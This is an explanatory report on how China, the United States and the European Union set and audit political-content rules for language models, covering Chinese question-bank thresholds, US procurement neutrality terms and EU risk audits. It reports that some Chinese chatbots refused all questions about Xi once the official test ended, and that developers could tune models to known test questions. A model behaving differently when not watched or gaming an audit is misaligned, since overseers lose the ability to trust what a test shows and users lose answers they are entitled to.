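# Government audits of AI models for political conformity or neutrality: China, the United States and the European Union

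## What governments are asking of AI models, and what an audit can examine

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a request. People ask LLMs about politics, among other things. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used conversational AI to inform their choice in an election. Governments have begun to set requirements for the political content of LLMs' replies. Compliance can be checked through a model audit, which is a structured check of a model, its records or its developer's procedures against a stated requirement. China, the United States and the European Union have each set requirements for political content, but the requirements differ in kind.

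The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who offers a text-generating service to the public in mainland China to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including patriotism and the rule of law. The article containing this requirement also prohibits content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image.

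The United States requires neutrality only in the models that the federal government buys, and companies may sell partisan models to anyone else. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) instructs agencies to procure only LLMs that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that developers do not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

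In the European Union, the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" their services create, including harm to civic discourse and elections. They must also reduce those risks and submit to independent audits, but the Act does not prescribe an answer to any political question. The European Commission brought ChatGPT under these duties in August 2026, with effect from January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

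Suppose a user asks a model whether Taiwan is part of China. The People's Republic claims the island, Taiwan has its own elected government, and many other states word their positions carefully. Chinese regulators consider one answer correct, and a model that endorses Taiwanese independence breaks their rules. An American agency would want the model to get the facts right, report that the status is disputed, and contain no slant that its developer had hidden. In the EU, the answer alone would not break the rules, but the provider has to show that it considered whether its service could distort public debate on such matters and acted on what it found. A model that repeats Beijing's position would therefore pass in China and probably cause problems in an American procurement, while a European auditor would treat the answer as one piece of evidence about how carefully the provider had done this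 work.

### Where slant can enter

The answer about Taiwan has several possible origins, and they matter because different audits reach different ones.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. If most of those documents call Taiwan a province, the resulting model, known as a base model, will tend to do the same. Chinese rules apply to pre-training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard for generative AI services, bars a data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and it requires providers who train on foreign text to combine it with domestic text. The standard's translators note that the Chinese word for "foreign" here covers Taiwan.

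Ceron and colleagues sampled the training text of three openly documented model families and sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Every dataset had between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, the balance of opinion in the data correlated closely with the models' stances (0.88, where 1 is the maximum). Most base models already showed this pattern. The result makes training text an obvious place to look for the source of the stances, though a correlation over eight issues does not prove that the text produced them.

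A base model makes a poor assistant, so the developer continues with post-training. This usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations, followed by a stage in which people or another model rate competing answers and the developer trains the model toward the preferred ones. The raters follow written instructions, and adding one line to prefer answers that call Taiwan a region of China would be enough to shift the model's answers on that question.

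Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that bias between countries arises in post-training. They tested seven base models and the chat version of each on short invented incidents between pairs of named countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to even-handed between China and its opponents, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the answers in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country, though with so few families this could still be chance. Qwen was also the only model that clearly favoured China after post-training.

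These results conflict less than the title of the second paper suggests. Ceron and colleagues measured models' views on policy issues, most of them domestic, while Bladon and Bent measured models' preferences between states. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model may have a preference that a forced choice does not reveal. An auditor who examined only one of the two stages could easily miss the source of a slant.

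Developers can also produce a slant on purpose. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) includes experimental models that researchers fine-tuned on politically skewed data to place them at a chosen point on the political spectrum. If a developer or owner did the same to a commercial product without disclosing it, that would be covert ideological tuning.

Three more layers sit outside the trained model. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator attaches to every conversation and that the user usually does not see. An operator can add "describe Taiwan as a province of China" and delete it later the same day without changing the model. Filters are separate programs that block a request before it reaches the model or withhold an answer before it reaches the user. A filter that reacts to the phrase "Taiwan independence" produces a refusal even where the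 model would have given a full and balanced reply. Many services also now search the web before they answer, so the reply depends on whether the search returns articles from a Chinese state news agency or a Taipei newspaper. Vermeulen and Lemoine single out the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources as a likely concern for European supervisors.

The U.S. Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which implements the executive order, lists what an agency may ask a vendor about: pre-training and post-training, system prompts, content filters, and changes by resellers who did not develop the model. It also lists any modification a company made to comply with another government's regulations. A vendor whose model had passed the Chinese test could therefore have to tell an American agency what it had changed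 to pass.

### What an auditor can look at

The easiest evidence to collect is the model's answers. In a black-box test, the auditor sends requests and judges only the responses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least this kind of test, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and because anyone with access can repeat the queries as often as they like. An auditor can ask the Taiwan question a thousand times, in several wordings and languages. Language can affect the answers. In Bladon and Bent's study, the chat model of the French company Mistral disfavoured France when the questions were in English and favoured it when they were in French, although in English the model gave so little weight to either permitted answer that the size of the shift is uncertain.

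*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of black-box tests. Auditors cannot try every possible request, so the result depends on which ones they think of. A developer who knows the questions can correct the model's behaviour on those alone. The tests also cannot show which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot declines to discuss Taiwan, the auditor does not learn whether post-training, the system prompt or a filter is responsible.

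In a white-box audit, the auditor also examines the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activity or its training records. An auditor who has the weights can run the model without its filters and see whether it still refuses. Using interpretability methods, which are meant to identify what a model's internal activity represents, the auditor may find that the model holds information it does not give out. A little further fine-tuning can also restore suppressed abilities. Developers guard their weights closely, and the Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to avoid demanding them where practicable.

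Auditors can also examine documents, such as lists of data sources, instructions to raters, the text of the system prompt and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues call access to this material "outside-the-box", since none of it is inside the model. It may be the most important evidence for the American rule, which forbids developers to encode partisan judgments *intentionally*. A rating guideline or an internal email might show what a developer intended, which no number of model answers about Taiwan can establish. But a guideline requiring raters to be fair does not show that the resulting model is fair.

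Finally, an auditor can examine the company, including who may change the system prompt, who has to approve the change, and whether anyone tests the model afterwards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should assess whole organisations, because a conclusion that is correct for one component can be wrong for the system. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its product. They are writing about safety and security rather than politics, but the warning also applies to a system prompt, which a company can rewrite in a minute.

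European audits rely heavily on this kind of evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs them, directs auditors to judge whether the provider identified and assessed its risks diligently, and gives them access to data, systems, staff and premises. A company can follow a careful procedure and still operate a slanted model. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring auditors to test the algorithms wherever they have reasonable doubts.

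### Who does the checking

In a first-party audit, the developer checks its own model. Nobody has better access to the model or a stronger interest in a clean result. Brundage and colleagues compare this arrangement to companies grading their own homework, and point to its poor record in other industries. A second-party audit is done by an organisation with its own stake in the outcome, typically a customer inspecting a supplier. A third-party audit is done by a body independent of both.

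Government audits belong mostly in the second group. An American agency is an ordinary customer. A Chinese regulator doesn't buy the models, but it also has a stake because it checks them against a requirement that the state wrote. Most writing on AI audits focuses on independence from the developer, which does not make an auditor independent of the government whose politics are in question.

Actual arrangements mix the types. Chinese providers test their own models against the national standard, and officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also put political questions to the models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Davies's *Communist AI?*. American agencies may rely on bias tests that the vendor ran itself. Hickok (2026) criticises the American memorandum for allowing this, and also for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The European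 audits are closest to the third-party model, but the provider chooses and hires the auditor, who draws up the criteria from controls and benchmarks that the provider supplies.

### Why a rule about politics needs a test

Nobody can identify a model's political tendencies by reading its code, which describes how to train and run it, or the billions of numbers in which those tendencies lie. A legal requirement about a model's politics therefore has little effect until there is a test, someone to run it and a standard for passing. This is why these mandates create a demand for audits. Much of what a mandate means in practice depends on choices that appear nowhere in the law, such as whether the test includes questions about Taiwan, which answers are acceptable and whether a refusal counts as a pass.

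China's national standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing by having its model refuse every question about China. The standard's numbers also determine how much each topic counts. If a provider's question bank contains the minimum of 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on separatism and national unity, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 on that topic. A model could fail all of them and lose only 2.5 percentage points. Officials who test a model with their own questions do not have to be this lenient.

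European auditors have no fixed pass mark to apply. They decide how large a shortcoming must be to affect their conclusion, then give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The American memorandum lists evidence that an agency may request, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke biased answers), benchmark scores for bias, and the prompt-pair test, which makes the same request from two opposed political sides and compares the answers. The vendor chooses the questions, and the memorandum sets no pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite decisions from the same results on Taiwan without either misapplying it.

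## China: models must uphold core socialist values and are tested before release

The Chinese government justifies controlling what chatbots write partly by citing risks that most governments would recognise. Seven ministries and agencies issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, and officials explained them in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a set of answers to journalists' questions. They said generative AI had brought new opportunities but also false information, discrimination and violations of people's rights over their personal data. They cited Xi Jinping's statement at a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China should develop general AI and take care to prevent its risks. They also said the Measures applied existing law, including the Cybersecurity Law, to a new technology.

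The internet regulator had used much the same reasoning for other media. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019) answers journalists' questions about new rules for online audio and video, which by then had hundreds of millions of users in China. The regulator warned that people could use these services, and deepfakes in particular, to endanger national security and disrupt social stability, and concluded that the companies running them needed a clear responsibility for content. Article 9 of the Interim Measures extends this to chatbots by making a provider responsible, as a producer of online content, for its model's output.

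There is a reasonable argument for holding companies responsible for their models' answers. A company chooses the training data, writes the instructions for its raters and decides when to release the model, so it can prevent a harmful answer more easily than a user or an official can. Chinese newspapers are already responsible for what they print, and exempting chatbots would let companies use them to publish what a newspaper editor could not. But the argument depends on who decides what is harmful. In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues point out that in China the Party decides which information counts as false. The social stability that officials want to protect includes the stability of the Party's rule.

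### What the Interim Measures require

The Measures cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or an API. They do not cover a bank that runs a model only for its own analysts, or a university that only studies one. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking it.

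Providers must use lawfully obtained data and models, write clear rules for the people who label training data, and handle complaints from the public. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report it to the authorities. The Measures also encourage, but do not require, "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content.

Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define the phrase, but it would probably cover a chatbot open to the general public. Officials can also inspect any provider, which must then explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms and give technical help.

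Violations of the Measures carry the penalties set in existing laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, circulate criticism of the company or order a correction, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. The harsher draft of April 2023 included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and required a government safety review for every model, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final text drops those fines and requires the review only for services offered to the public. It also requires companies to take effective measures against forbidden content, whereas the draft required them to prevent it in every case.

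Nothing in the Measures tells a company how many bad answers are too many. For that, providers turn to a technical standard.

### The standard and its 31 risks

National Technical Committee 260, which works on China's cybersecurity standards, published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in February 2024. A draft national standard followed in May 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both the first and final versions, and DeepSeek also helped draft the final one.

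These documents have less legal force than their tone suggests. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise on the May 2024 draft, describes the draft as not legally binding but possibly binding in practice, because companies use it to prepare the documents they file. TC260-003 set out its pass marks as requirements, but the national standard includes only one of them, the 90% mark for safe answers, in its main text. The refusal marks are in an appendix "for reference", along with the sample sizes, question banks and keyword library.

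Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. The table gives the minimum number of test questions a provider should have for each group in its main question bank.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Political? | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | Three plainly, four depending on use | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | Mostly not | 450 |
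| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | No | 100 |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, health | Mostly not | 140 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Errors in medical or financial information | Mostly not | 40 |

The three plainly political risks are incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system; harm to national security or the national image; and incitement of separatism or damage to national unity and social stability. Terrorism, ethnic hatred, "false and harmful information" and a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits may be political, depending on how officials apply these categories. The last item in the group, violence and pornography, has nothing to do with socialism in any ordinary sense, and most of the list would be familiar to compliance officers in any country.

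The political questions can cover a wide range of subjects. Colville and colleagues reproduce a set of sample questions that they believe the standards committee wrote as examples for companies to follow. One question, listed under separatism, is about using social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. Another, under subversion, is about when human rights can serve as a tool to destabilise a country, and a question about artists exploring marginal boundaries is listed under ethnic hatred. The only question on biological weapons is about accusing a country of developing them without evidence, not about how to make them. Companies almost certainly use other questions too, but the set suggests what the regulator has in mind.

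### Checks on training data

The checks begin before training. A provider checks each data source against the 5% limit on illegal and unhealthy content both before and after collecting from it, then filters all the remaining data. In the final check, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software also scans at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that portion must be clean.

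People who label data for fine-tuning must be trained in the relevant law and pass an assessment. When they label examples meant to make the model safer, a second person must approve every item.

The provider keeps a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords for the filtering and updates it at least weekly. Each of the eight risks in the core socialist values group needs at least 200 keywords and each kind of discrimination at least 100, while the other three groups need none. Bit Wise takes this as evidence that the standard is mainly for political censorship.

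Outsiders would struggle to verify much of this. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data sources are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can use forbidden data and hide it. Alibaba has publicly asked for lighter controls on training data in exchange for stricter ones on output.

### Three question banks

After training, the provider tests the model's answers with three separate sets of questions. The figures below are the same in TC260-003 and the national standard.

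The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The provider draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must pass. Human reviewers judge one sample, and software judges another. Both documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. Taken literally, this definition prevents a provider from reaching 90% by filtering out bad answers before they reach the user.

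A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all on core socialist values or discrimination. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more of these questions.

The third bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse. They cover nine subjects related to China, including its political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The provider again samples at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Under the national standard, missing any of the three marks makes the result non-compliant.

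At the minimum sizes, the three plainly political risks account for 150 of the main bank's 2,000 questions, so a model could fail all 150 and still score 92.5%. Press reports that describe a 2,000-question ideological test are therefore misleading about this bank. The bank of questions to refuse is much stricter, because the same three risks make up at least 60 of its 500 questions. A model that answered all 60 could refuse at most 88% of the bank and would fail.

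Sampling adds an element of luck. Suppose that a model would refuse 93% of all the questions it ought to refuse. In a sample of 300 it will refuse 279 on average, six short of the 285 it needs. But the number varies from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the model has roughly a one-in-ten chance of passing:

$$P(X \ge 285) \approx 0.10, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(300,\ 0.93)$$

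The standard does not limit the number of attempts. With a fresh sample each time, this model would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven tries. A model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95% would fail by chance more than four times in ten. These figures assume a question bank much larger than the sample. If the bank has only 500 questions and the model refuses 93% of them, a sample of 300 covers most of the bank, and the chance of passing on each try falls to about one in forty.

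### Why the limit on refusals matters

Because the third bank makes blanket refusals risky, a company can no longer satisfy the state by training its model to refuse to discuss the political system. The model has to discuss it, and its answers must avoid the 31 risks, so engineers must train it to respond acceptably on the subjects they would rather avoid.

McMorrow and Hu (2024), in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, a Financial Times report, found companies working on this problem. They gave examples of questions, such as whether China has human rights and whether Xi is a great leader. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao gave the reporters a long list of Xi's achievements and called him "undoubtedly a great leader". The start-up 01.AI's model gave a more balanced answer that mentioned critics' complaints about human rights, but an apology then replaced it. A chatbot engineer said companies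 filter answers this way because they cannot fully control what the model writes.

The standard's 5% limit on refusals applies only to questions that the model should answer, although the report applies it to all questions put to the model. The limit leaves some room for a model to refuse a whole topic. Of the 500 questions in the bank that the model should answer, only 20 need to be on China's political system. A model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would have a refusal rate of 4% and would normally pass. If it also refused all 20 questions on Chinese history, the rate would rise to 8% and it would fail.

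### Filing and the regulator's own tests

The provider writes up its self-assessment in a report. Under TC260-003, it marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. Where it does not conform, it explains what it has done and how it plans to comply. If it has used a different method to the same effect, it has to prove that the method works. At least three responsible people sign the report, including the company's legal representative. The national standard leaves out these formalities and is intended as a reference for regulators and outside testing bodies as well as providers.

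The company submits its labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions when it files the model, according to Bit Wise. The authorities also get access to the model before release and run their own tests, so meeting the standard is necessary for approval but not sufficient. TC260-003 allowed companies to hire an outside agency for the self-assessment, but industry insiders said in 2024 that almost none did.

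The law specifies almost nothing about how officials should test models. It requires providers to cooperate with inspections and inspectors to protect trade secrets. The Measures do not require officials to publish their questions, meet a deadline or explain why a model failed.

Most of what is known about the official tests comes from people in the industry, many of them anonymous. McMorrow and Hu reported that the Cyberspace Administration had required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others to undergo a review by officials in its local offices. The officials put large batches of questions to each model, many of them about political sensitivities and Xi, and also reviewed the training data and safety procedures. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special team did the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed the first time without a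 clear explanation, and its staff asked peers at other firms what might be wrong. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months.

This is one anonymous account and may not be typical of other companies. But other evidence also suggests that the official tests are stricter than the written standard. NetEase, a technology company that sells help with compliance, has said that provincial offices of the regulator often demand higher scores. According to Bit Wise, NetEase advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions for the main bank and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase profits if its customers believe the tests are hard, but its advice on refusals makes sense even if the tests are no stricter than the written standard, because a model with a true refusal rate of 97% would pass a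 300-question sample about 98% of the time.

The Wall Street Journal reported higher numbers in July 2024, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The standard's minimums are 2,000 and 500, so a company could hardly plan its filing from the standard alone.

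Colville and colleagues note that the regulator's exact criteria remain unknown, and that companies do not publish their assessments, keyword lists or questions. This uncertainty probably makes companies more cautious than a published test would. They cannot aim just above a known pass mark, and a company that does not know why it failed has reason to remove anything an official might dislike. The secrecy also helps the regulator by making it harder to train models specifically for the test.

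Companies have kept releasing models despite this process. Colville and colleagues report that the number approved for public use rose by 34% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

### After release

Providers still have duties after approval. The national standard requires them to screen what users type, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and update their question banks at least monthly. They must also repeat the safety assessment after an important model update, although the standard does not define "important". TC260-003 also required providers to act against users, for example by suspending service, after three improper requests in a row or five in one day. The national standard lets each provider choose the threshold, as long as it announces the rule.

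McMorrow and Hu reported that some models refused all questions about Xi once the official test was over. Moonshot's chatbot Kimi rejected most such questions. "Once they go live, no one is watching," a developer in Shanghai told them. If the developer is right, the limit on refusals works much less well after the test than during it. Refusing is rational for the company, since an unnecessary refusal annoys a user while a bad answer about Xi could put its permit at risk.

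The national standard relaxes some of the earlier rules. TC260-003 required any service built on another company's foundation model to use one that had been filed with the regulator, which some readers took as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. The national standard drops this requirement, along with an instruction to check users' input in every conversation in order to guide the model toward "positive" content. It also adds a requirement that models running on a user's own device include a keyword-based safety check and receive updated keyword lists whenever the device is online.

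The regulator seems to apply these requirements more strictly at some times than at others. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders reassert ideological control when they feel strong and give more weight to growth when they don't. DeepSeek's success made them more confident about AI while the economy was weak, so they now have reasons both to tighten control and to prioritize growth.

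Recent reports fit either reading. In the December 2025 Wall Street Journal article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, Woo (2025) described strict enforcement under rules that Beijing had formalised the month before. According to the text reprinted by Magzter, the rules include filtered training data and an ideological test before release, and the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of content.

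A visitor to several Chinese AI companies in 2026, however, was told that the regulator was "relatively hands-off" for the time being, though he heard this in a single late-night conversation. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, his account of the visit, also says he had found models from Z.ai and Moonshot more willing to discuss sensitive subjects than those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. He suspected that company culture explained this better than the regulator's influence did, but admits that this is a hypothesis. Still, approved models would probably not differ so much if the official test tightly fixed their answers.

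### Scores and the business of passing

Chinese researchers have built public tests that resemble the official one. The best-known result dates from 2024, when a laboratory at Fudan University asked a range of models about core socialist values. McMorrow and Hu reported that ByteDance's model came first, with a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.1%. These scores are not comparable with the standard's 90%, because the laboratory had chosen difficult questions. Fudan had also helped to draft TC260-003.

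C-Eval, a test from 2023, has 13,948 multiple-choice questions, including some on Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025). It shows whether a model knows the official doctrine, but a model that knows it may not follow it in conversation. In early 2024 a state-backed institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, produced a safety benchmark of 400,000 Chinese prompts.

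*ChineseSafe* (Jing, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can recognise forbidden content, using 205,034 examples. These include politically sensitive text and words disguised with variant or similar-sounding characters, a common way around keyword filters. Many of the models had weaknesses that could create legal risks for their providers in China. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses a test set called CNSafe, whose five categories match the five groups in the standard.

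*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), the most recent comparison, found that Chinese models scored higher than foreign ones in every category. Their lead was larger on core socialist values and compliance with the constitution, and smaller on commercial matters, where both groups behaved much alike. One would expect this pattern if Chinese developers train specifically for the political requirements. However, the high scores depend on refusals of ambiguous or borderline requests. The benchmark sorts answers only into compliant, factually non-compliant and non-compliant in opinion, so it does not penalize a model for refusing too much, although such a model could fail the national standard.

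Some firms now specialise in helping AI companies pass the official test. McMorrow and Hu spoke to staff at firms offering such help in 2024, and Woo reported on specialised agencies in December 2025. An agency with many clients can learn from each failure what officials object to, and can sell the kind of explanation that the Hangzhou company had to collect from its peers. Its clients' models may end up doing well only on the questions officials tend to ask. Bit Wise notes that the standard's tests consist of single questions and answers, with no attempt to trick the model. A hypothetical model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 could pass and still describe the shootings when a user asks for examples of foreign misinformation about them. However, Bit Wise adds that commercial Chinese chatbots resist tricks this simple, partly because many close the conversation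 after a refusal.

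## The United States: neutrality as a condition of federal purchase

A company whose chatbot fails an American test loses the federal government as a customer but can still sell the same product to everyone else, whereas a company that fails the Chinese test cannot offer its chatbot to the public. The Trump administration's case depends on this difference. In Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, President Trump acknowledged that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, but said it had a duty not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

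### The administration's case

The order accuses developers of building political aims into their models at the expense of accuracy. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the usual American term for policies meant to improve the representation and treatment of groups such as women and racial minorities. It gives three examples without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

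The first example is recognisably Google's Gemini, whose image generator produced pictures of this kind in February 2024. Google suspended images of people and said it had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. This is strong evidence for the administration's view, because Google made the change on purpose, users could not see it, and some of the pictures were plainly false. A portrait of George Washington as a Black man is inaccurate under any theory of political neutrality. The example is still an odd one for this order, whose binding terms apply to models that write text. For image tools, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later told agencies to draw on its guidance only "where practicable".

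The argument from purchasing does not depend on any of the examples. An official might use a model to summarise thousands of public comments on a proposal to raise the minimum wage. The official needs an accurate summary but would have trouble noticing if the model regularly gave one side more space, and the people who wrote the comments would never find out. A vendor who knew about this bias and did not disclose it would be selling a defective product, whichever side the bias favoured, and a buyer can reasonably insist on one without the defect. The argument does not settle who decides which judgments count as ideological, and critics who object on free-speech grounds begin with that question.

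### Two principles and an exception

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", which most buyers would want from any model.

The neutrality principle is harder to interpret because it combines two requirements. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological ...", which concerns the product. Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments", which concerns their intent. A model can fail the first requirement even if its developer meets the second, for example by absorbing a slant from training text collected without a political aim, as the results of Ceron and colleagues suggest can happen.

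The ban on encoding judgments has an exception for judgments "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The first half covers ordinary requests, so a speechwriter who asks for a one-sided case against the minimum wage should get one. The second half requires disclosure, and the order directed OMB to let vendors meet this requirement by publishing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A company could apparently build an assistant with an openly conservative or socialist outlook, publish its instructions, and comply with the ban. The order does not settle whether such an assistant would still be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool.

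The exception makes the federal rule considerably milder than the order's title, *Preventing Woke AI*, suggests, but agencies dropped much of the exception when they turned the principles into contract terms.

### What the memorandum requires

OMB issued its memorandum, M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. Since then, civilian and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations have had to include terms on the Unbiased AI Principles in every new solicitation or order for an LLM. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and to give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles.

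OMB exempted national security systems from these duties, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can. An agency that downloads a model under a free open-source licence need not apply the contract terms, but should check the model against the principles before using it. The memorandum also does not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI, such as a consultant's use of a chatbot to draft invoices. Agencies decide whether to apply the terms to models they build, or to AI other than LLMs.

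For any other LLM, the agency must ask the vendor for four things. The first is an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product. The second is a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, known risks and benchmark scores. The third is guidance for users, such as tutorials. The fourth is a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be a general email inbox.

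A large developer probably already has most of this on its website. None of the four items is a test for political slant, so a vendor could supply them all without checking how its model answers political questions.

An agency that needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot, can request other information besides the training methods, filters and bias tests already described. It can ask what instructions the model follows when information is incomplete or open to interpretation, and which parts of the training took place outside the United States, and in which country. It can also ask for features that make the model cite its sources and, in some cases, for benchmark scores in several languages. The request about changes made for other governments covers any government except the federal one, including American states. A vendor might therefore have to disclose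 changes it made to satisfy a California law as well as any it made for the Chinese government.

OMB gave agencies wide discretion to require less of vendors. It noted, for instance, that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. It also noted that agencies often buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. The executive order had already directed OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid over-prescription and, where practicable, not require vendors to hand over model weights. Most agencies therefore have to rely on black-box tests and the vendor's own documents.

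Agencies should identify the relevant requirements as "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment. This supports ending the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, so a single slanted answer would not be enough. Under the order, a vendor whose contract ends this way must also pay the cost of taking the system out of service. Calling a term material can also matter under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a company that knowingly misrepresents its compliance.

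The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. The executive order has no expiry date, so agencies could still have the same duty but no current instructions for carrying it out.

### The Energy Department's tests

The memorandum contains no guidance for contracting officers on how to write a neutrality term. The Energy Department provided a ready-made clause, "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles", in its acquisition letter of 8 May 2026. The clause is for service contracts involving AI and binds subcontractors at every level. The letter also covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons stockpile.

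The Energy Department's clause removes intent from part of the definition of neutrality. A model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". A separate provision still forbids intentionally partisan framing in answers to general questions. A contractor whose model had acquired an unintended slant from ordinary web text would comply with the executive order's ban on encoding judgments but could still breach the clause. The change makes the requirement much harder to meet but easier to check, since an auditor can measure a pattern in the answers without having to prove the developer's intent.

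The contract clause's exception for users is also narrower than the order's. The clause allows a partisan answer when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The order also exempts judgments the user can readily see, but that exemption appears only in the letter's definitions, not in the clause. A vendor that published a slanted system prompt might therefore satisfy the order but could not count on satisfying the clause.

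Contractors must run documented evaluations for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, and update them periodically. The evaluations include prompt-pair tests and ambiguity tests "where feasible". In a prompt-pair test, the contractor might ask for one letter to a senator in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it, then compare their length and quality and check whether the model added warnings to only one. For ambiguity, the clause refers to comparing "ambiguous versus straightforward prompts". The contractor might ask what the federal minimum wage is and then whether it is fair, presumably to see whether a model that answers the first question correctly takes sides on the second. There is a separate dispute over whether such tests measure neutrality at all.

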